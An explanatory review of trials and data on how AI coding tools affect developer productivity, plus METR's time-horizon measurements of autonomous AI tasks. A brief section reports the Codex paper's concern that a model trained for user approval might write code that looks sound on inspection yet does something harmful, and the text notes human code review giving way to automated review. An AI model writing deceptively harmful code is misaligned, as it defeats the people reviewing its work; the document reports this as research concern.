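In the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft trial, offering developers Copilot raised their pull requests by 3.9%. The share of developers using Copilot was on average about 18 percentage points higher in the group offered it than in the other group, so the estimated effect on a user was 3.9 / 0.18, or about 22%. Dividing by 0.18 also multiplies the random error, which was already about as large as the 3.9% effect. For their main estimates, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups.

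| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 316 | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. It weights each company's result by its precision, so Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer, which had the most developers, gets only 6%. The headline figure of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence look broader than it is.

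Accenture had begun an earlier trial but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Records of who had used Copilot were incomplete, and Cui and colleagues estimated that pull requests fell by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

Less experienced staff seemed to benefit more. Among Microsoft developers who used Copilot, pull requests rose by 39% for newer staff and 13% for longer-serving staff. They rose by 40% for junior staff and 7% for senior staff. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive. Newer staff were clearly more likely to try Copilot, and 82% of them did, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff.

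The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the work after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

### Why 55.8% and 26% are not on the same scale

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the company experiments "roughly halved" the figure from the web server experiment. But 55.8% is a reduction in time and 26% is an increase in the number of tasks. Someone who needs 55.8% less time for each task can do

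1 / (1 − 0.558) = 2.26

times as many in an hour, an increase of 126%. The confidence interval of 21% to 89% becomes a factor of between 1.3 and 9. Peng and colleagues themselves described their result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, which understates it. On a common scale, the gain fell from 126% to 26%, or by about four fifths.

Even with the units converted, the two experiments measured different things. Peng and colleagues timed people on one new, self-contained coding task, while Cui and colleagues counted the tasks developers finished in a working week that also included meetings, design and reviewing other people's code. If coding makes up 37% of the work on a typical task, and Copilot cuts that part by 55.8% while everything else takes as long as before, total time falls by about 21% and the developer completes 26% more tasks. Both results could therefore be correct for the same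 tool, although neither experiment measured how much of the work was coding.

Google's own randomised trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, came out in between, in 2024. Developers with AI tools were about 21% faster. If that means they took 21% less time, they could do 27% more such tasks in an hour. Borg and colleagues note that senior developers gained more than junior ones in this trial, the opposite of the pattern at Microsoft.

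None of these experiments measured the value of the software. Developers could finish more features and still add little value if customers didn't want them. The number of pull requests is also a rough measure of output, since a pull request may correct a spelling mistake or add a major feature. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, which makes the count more useful. But if Copilot led developers to split their work into smaller pieces, the count would rise without developers doing any more work.

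### 187 measures of productivity

Researchers still measure different things. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI assistants and developers' productivity or related outcomes such as satisfaction. They found 187 distinct measures after merging those that differed only in wording. A typical paper used about five.

Some of this variety is reasonable, since stress and lines of code are both worth studying. But the 27 papers that set out to study productivity itself used 91 measures. Even "time to complete a task" could mean a number of minutes, a percentage change, a survey score or a remark in an interview. Wittig and colleagues concluded that researchers could usually compare the direction of such results, such as faster or slower, but not their size.

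The choice of measure also affects how good AI looks. In the productivity papers, 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Some surveys made it hard for developers to report a slowdown, because disagreeing with the statement that AI improves their productivity could mean either that it makes no difference or that it slows them down.

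The reviewers also found little agreement on which circumstances matter. The papers discussed 44 factors that might have affected their results, such as experience and the difficulty of the task, but 21 of these appeared in a single paper, about a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. When studies leave out such details, it is hard to tell whether their findings about the tools conflict or whether they tested the tools on different people and tasks.

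### Early warnings about AI that helps build AI

In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky named programming by AI as a possible next warning sign. When Codex and AlphaCode appeared, AI developers began to describe it as a possible cause of further AI progress as well.

In July 2021 Chen and colleagues wrote that Codex could "accelerate some instances of machine learning development", which might make misuse easier. They based this on Codex being fairly good at routine machine learning code that resembled its training data. They expected a limited overall gain in programmers' productivity, because engineers also spend time talking to colleagues, writing designs and upgrading old systems.

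In early 2022, Li and colleagues warned in the AlphaCode paper that, in the longer term, coding ability could lead to systems that "recursively write and improve themselves" and so advance very quickly. They gave no date or probability, and the warning took up two sentences of a long paper on competitive programming.

Both warnings appeared in papers by AI developers, but some AI developers were also worried about AI risk. Miles Brundage, who had analysed AlphaGo in 2016, co-wrote the Codex paper, as did Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to lead Anthropic by the time it appeared, and Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR.

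Chen and colleagues also found that when a programmer's existing code contained subtle mistakes, Codex tended to add worse code than it could write, because it imitated the existing code. This gap grew with model size. The researchers feared that a more capable model, trained to win users' approval, might write code that looked good even on careful inspection but did something harmful.

One forecast in the 2021 paper "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" has held up well. The paper reported that Codex was worse than simple existing tools at finding security flaws, but expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding the kinds those tools missed. Five years later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding serious vulnerabilities in large numbers.

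These first warnings came before the productivity trials had results, so the trials played no part in them. When Peng and colleagues published their results in 2023, they discussed jobs and economic growth rather than AI research. The trials were weak evidence that AI would speed up its own development, since writing a toy web server involves none of the work of choosing and running experiments on new models.

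## AI-assisted programming in trials and companies, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, METR reported that AI tools had made a group of experienced programmers slower, although the programmers believed AI had saved them time. Most earlier trials had found gains. Because faster programming could speed up AI research, a wrong estimate of the gain could make forecasts of AI progress too fast or too slow. Later studies of newer tools mostly found gains again, but their size depended heavily on what researchers counted.

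### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe an experiment with 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers had on average five years' experience with their own project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The experiment had four steps:

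1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the task, made any changes that reviewers asked for, and reported the total time.

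Developers in the AI condition could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The earlier company trials counted pull requests, which could rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces when using AI. This design avoided that problem because developers defined each task before the coin flip. Every developer also worked both with and without AI, which reduced the effect of differences in skill.

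Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a developer allowed to use AI would finish about 16% fewer tasks in the same time. The unadjusted average times differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

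The trial is better evidence against a large gain than for a slowdown. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the true slowdown may have been small, but all the forecasts were far outside the interval. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while 34 economists had predicted a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

### Why developers lost time without noticing

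Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so may have used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. With 16 developers, the trial was too small to show how much each cause mattered.

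Screen recordings of 74 tasks showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle more often. In a comment on the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described looking at social media while the AI worked and staying there long after it had finished. The participant thought this had been a bigger problem in earlier work than during the trial.

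After the experiment, developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, so using it had barely changed their opinion. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two times for the same task. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

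Self-reports of time saved can be too low as well as too high. Participants in the 2022 web server experiment underestimated how much time Copilot saved them, so researchers can't correct survey results by subtracting a standard amount.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot. They also had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for the projects in the study without help, though the agents left out documentation and tests. AI was therefore closer to being able to do this kind of work than the 19% figure might suggest.

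### The follow-up of late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use more capable agents, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

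Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows a gain. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason.

A hypothetical example shows how withholding tasks biases the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six take 9.5 hours each and the other four take 4 hours each. This cuts the total from 100 hours to 73, a saving of 27%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial measures a cut from 60 hours to 57, a saving of 5%. The coin flip can't correct this because it only makes the comparison fair among submitted tasks.

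Developers could also abandon tasks after random assignment. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, the rest make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse, but it thought the main cause was higher expectations of AI. The refusals show that developers valued AI, but not that it saved them time, since many participants in the first trial had also liked Cursor enough to keep using it.

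*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, gives a rough idea of how large the bias might be. AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped the missing ones about as much as it helped the top of the sample, TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20%. But one developer told METR of avoiding tasks that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20, a far larger saving than TFD assumed, and there is no way to tell from the data how common such tasks were.

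### Three ways to calculate uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's output in a given time. In a note on how to measure it, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works an eight-hour day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

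The work an engineer used to do in an eight-hour day would now take six hours with AI, an uplift of 1.33. The work the engineer now does in eight hours would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in the value of the engineer's work should fall between the two, because the extra pull requests are worth something but were not worth the time they would have taken without AI.

The gap widens as AI improves. If AI cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the uplift would be 1.67 on the old tasks, 3 on the new ones and, under METR's assumptions, 2.24 in value. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

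This helps to explain some very high figures from METR itself. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without AI. For the seven people in the analysis, the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time they had spent. METR treated these figures as a rough upper limit on the true uplift. They cover only tasks for which staff chose to use Claude Code, and in one small sample almost half of the estimated time was for work that the staff member would not have done without AI.

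In the same data, the person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran little more than one. METR's trials may have missed some gains from working this way because developers had to record a separate time for every task, which is hard for someone who works on one task while an agent does another.

### What workers said about AI's value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference fits METR's argument that people use AI to do extra work of lower value.

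On one of these questions, respondents put the value of AI to their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. They estimated the first figure from memory, and it covers the same months in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. The groups were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody has checked the survey answers against measured output.

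METR warned that the survey answers could be too high, because developers in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

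### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company would judge progress by the number of pull requests each engineer merged into the product per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

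AI may not have caused all of that increase, because nobody had randomly assigned developers to use it, and those who started early were already much more productive than their coworkers. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate was that by April 2026 AI had raised output by 46%. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant, but these methods may underestimate a gain that grows over time.

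A target can also lead people to raise the count without doing more work. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if developers were splitting up their work. Output of both new features and small fixes rose. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But people were also checking less, and a team can't reverse a mistake that nobody has noticed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. He and colleagues acknowledge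 that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

In interviews and a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that the growing volume of AI-assisted code led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review code found it no easier to keep up. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) found that engineers had begun to shift from writing code to checking it before the most capable agents arrived. In surveys in October 2024 and April 2025, 82% of the engineers said they spent less time writing code.

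The company was close to a best case for AI. It put no limit on spending, and its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. That fits METR's first trial, in which experts working on old, complex projects gained nothing.

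### From writing code to releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effects through to finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared people who began using an AI tool with similarly active developers from one year earlier. A comparison group from the same period would have been less useful because many of its members might have been using AI privately.

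They distinguished autocomplete tools, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the estimated percentage increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
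| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

The much-quoted 180% increase in coding activity refers to commits and is the sum of three effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately, partly on different people. The autocomplete figure comes from developers who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the other two from developers who adopted agents in 2025. The 180% figure is also an average of individual percentage changes, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. The least active developers gained most. For the most active quarter, the three effects add up to about 90%.

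People often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two tools that do not use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits afterward. The timing of adoption may therefore explain some of AI's measured effect, but probably not most of it.

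Even the 30% rise in releases may overstate the benefit to users. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues, using the number of ratings to estimate use, found no increase in the new apps' total use in their first three months. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps were poor, or people had no time to find and try them.

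### Better models or more practice

Demirer et al. and He et al. both found that the gains grew over time, but they differ on the likely reason. At the company He et al. studied, output rose as developers used AI more. The models also improved over the same months, and He et al. could not separate the effect of greater use from that of better models. When they tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, they found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases.

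Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off during 2025, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. Copilot's first users worked with a model that barely changed, and their gains did not grow. This suggests that better models were the main cause of the rise, although the evidence rests largely on one release.

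Forecasters need to know which explanation is right. Gains that come mostly from practice should level off once developers have learned to use the tools, while gains that come mostly from the models should continue as long as the models improve.

### The bottleneck formula

A large gain in coding can produce a small gain in finished software because people also have to decide what to build, check the code and release it. Suppose coding makes up a share *s* of the work, AI makes it *k* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The speed-up of the whole job is then

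speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If coding is 30% of the work and becomes twice as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.18 times as fast (1 / (0.7 + 0.15)). If AI wrote the code instantly, the whole job would be only about 1.43 times as fast (1 / 0.7).

The formula can reconcile the 179% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases. If the increase in commits means that coding became 2.8 times as fast, coding would have to be about 36% of the work. That share is plausible, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure it.

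Their own model allows for extra code to replace some of the human effort at the next stage. If output at one stage rises by a factor A, output at the next stage rises by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the output of the one before it, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete data best, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete increased lines of code by a factor of 3.28. With these values, the predicted increase in files changed is a factor of 1.54, close to the measured 1.51. In the model, even an unlimited supply of code would increase files changed by a factor of only 1.59.

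Supervised agents exceeded that limit, multiplying the number of files changed by 2.87. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also doing some of the work at later stages. Bottlenecks therefore limit the gain only while people still do the remaining work at their old speed. If reviewing is another 20% of the work in the earlier example, and AI makes that twice as fast too, the speed-up of the whole job rises from 1.18 to 1.33.

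He's company got around part of its bottleneck by letting automated reviews replace some human ones. This is troubling for people worried about losing control of AI, because human review is also a chance to catch harmful or badly flawed code.

The share *s* has to refer to the work people did before they had AI. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with an agent that makes the coding four times as fast. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the uplift is 2.5. But if coding took up half the day before AI, the formula gives an uplift of 1.6 on the old work. The 2.5 figure is higher because it includes all the extra code as if it had been worth writing by hand.

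### Which claims the evidence supports

METR's first trial is evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 caused no large gain for experts doing short tasks in mature projects they knew well, but it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The second trial indicates a likely gain by late 2025 but can't establish its size. Trials of this kind become less reliable as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and giving all participants the same fixed tasks.

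Data from He's company show that, in favourable conditions, developers can merge twice as many changes within ten months. AI probably caused a substantial part of that increase, though not necessarily all of it. In the GitHub data, the evidence that gains shrink between code and releases is stronger than the evidence for the 180% figure, because developers who adopted AI at a busy time would tend to produce more at every stage.

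Surveys measure what workers believe about AI, and records of work with agents suggest an upper limit on the time saved. Neither is good evidence that programmers are three or ten times as productive.

None of these studies measured the speed of AI research, and programming is only one part of that work. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they were doing eight times as much research.

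## How long a software task AI can finish

Productivity trials measure people working with AI, but METR also measures what AI can do alone. Its well-known chart shows each leading model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

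Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out a certain type of file from a list of four names. In an eight-hour task, the goal is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.
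2. They paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves.
3. They ran each model about eight times on every task, with software that let it use tools, and a computer scored each run as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
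5. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

The curve in the fourth step is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

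Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's best fit is h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than a one-hour task, so the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
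| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

This model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

METR explains in its announcement of the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), why task length is a sensible measure. AI agents seemed to fail more often because they could not string many actions together than because they lacked the skill for a single step. Consistent with this, the logarithm of the time a task takes humans explained about 80% of the variation in models' success rates.

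### What an hour means on the chart

A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Giving a model more of the same work does not lengthen its horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves.

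The "skilled human" is also someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI did about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times. On code like this, a task that takes a contractor ten hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours. This helps explain how AI could have a horizon of about an hour in early 2025 and still slow down the experienced developers in METR's trial.

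A 50% success rate is an average over different tasks. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can therefore tell whether to rely on the model more or less than the average suggests.

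### Results from 2019 to 2026

Most of the figures below come from a January 2026 update, in which METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of leading models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
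| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that puts the latest models' horizon at about a work week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

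The newest figures are the least certain. METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and attempts thousands of times and re-estimating the horizon each time. A model's horizon depends heavily on where it starts to fail, and by early 2026 the best models failed few of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Adding or removing a few long tasks could therefore change the estimate a lot. METR's David Rein told Lee that the measurements had become extremely noisy, and by May METR had posted a notice on its web page that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

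Apart from adding longer tasks, METR's main answer to the noise is that the trend is more certain than any single point on it. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth from one model to the next will be about right. This argument is weaker when only the newest models can finish the long tasks, because any error in those tasks then affects only the end of the trend.

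### Seven months or 3.6 months

To measure the trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. Horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. That is about seven months. Kinniment and colleagues put the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. The difference is larger than it may look:

- doubling every 7 months: 2^(12/7) = 3.3 times a year
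- doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(12/3.6) = 10 times a year

At the slower rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026 and to 27 hours only by the end of 2027.

Growth probably sped up mostly around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and did not suddenly double in speed during 2026. The seven-month figure is an average that goes back to 2019. In its January update, METR had already measured a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 89-day figure is slightly faster than the November one. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around 2024 in other measures.

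The choice of tasks also affects the rate. With the old set and mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new set was better but acknowledged that it measured something slightly different.

Small differences in the doubling time greatly change forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to project a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that started at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length around September 2027.

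### Unrealistic tasks and few human testers

Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He cited METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. None of the tasks involve working with or against anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom has severe consequences.

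Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. In another test, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source projects, the doubling time was even shorter, at around 70 days. But that trend relied on estimates of how long the problems would take people, which may have been too low for the easier problems.

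Both tests still relied on automatic scoring, which can miss many problems. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Later work has included tasks that a computer can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI for its November report, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Naam raises a similar objection based on research tasks at OpenAI and Google.

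Witkin is therefore right that the chart isn't a list of jobs AI can do, but he goes too far in saying it is hard to find anything of substance in the chart. A model that can finish a 12-hour programming task with a clear goal can do things that a model limited to one-hour tasks can't, even if both are poor at choosing the goal.

His second complaint was that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of people. The original study used more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work, but on everything except the shortest tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, or roughly three or four successes for each task that people had timed. Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years' experience.

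In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much METR's handling of human completion times affects its time horizons. METR treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since people who fail would presumably have needed longer than those who succeed. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

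The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. Multiplying all the human times by the same number moves every point on a logarithmic scale up or down equally, so the slope does not change. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

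### The 50% threshold

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but thought the chart's premise was flawed. He objected to rating a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person. He also objected to rating a model by the length of the problems it gets right half the time, since an employee who failed at half of all assignments would soon lose the job.

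METR replies that a stricter success threshold shortens the horizons but hardly changes how fast they grow. In the original study, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days at 50%. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability, but METR has not been able to measure horizons at such levels. At a 99% success rate, a model may fail only one task in a hundred, so a single faulty task in a set of that size would account for the only failure allowed. METR expects a similar trend at these levels, but this is an extrapolation.

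Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

For a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than the formula gives, so very reliable work may be even further off than these figures indicate.

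How useful the 50% figure is depends on what happens when the model fails. A programmer whose tests catch bad code can run the model again. So can an attacker trying to break into a computer network, who may need to succeed only once. A hospital that lets a model change patients' prescriptions can't rely on retrying. The 50% horizon is therefore more informative about some kinds of misuse than about whether AI is ready to replace careful professionals.

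### Whether AI capability has a scale at all

In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argued that AI has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer means the same rise in temperature. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Without such a scale, people can't say whether AI is speeding up or slowing down.

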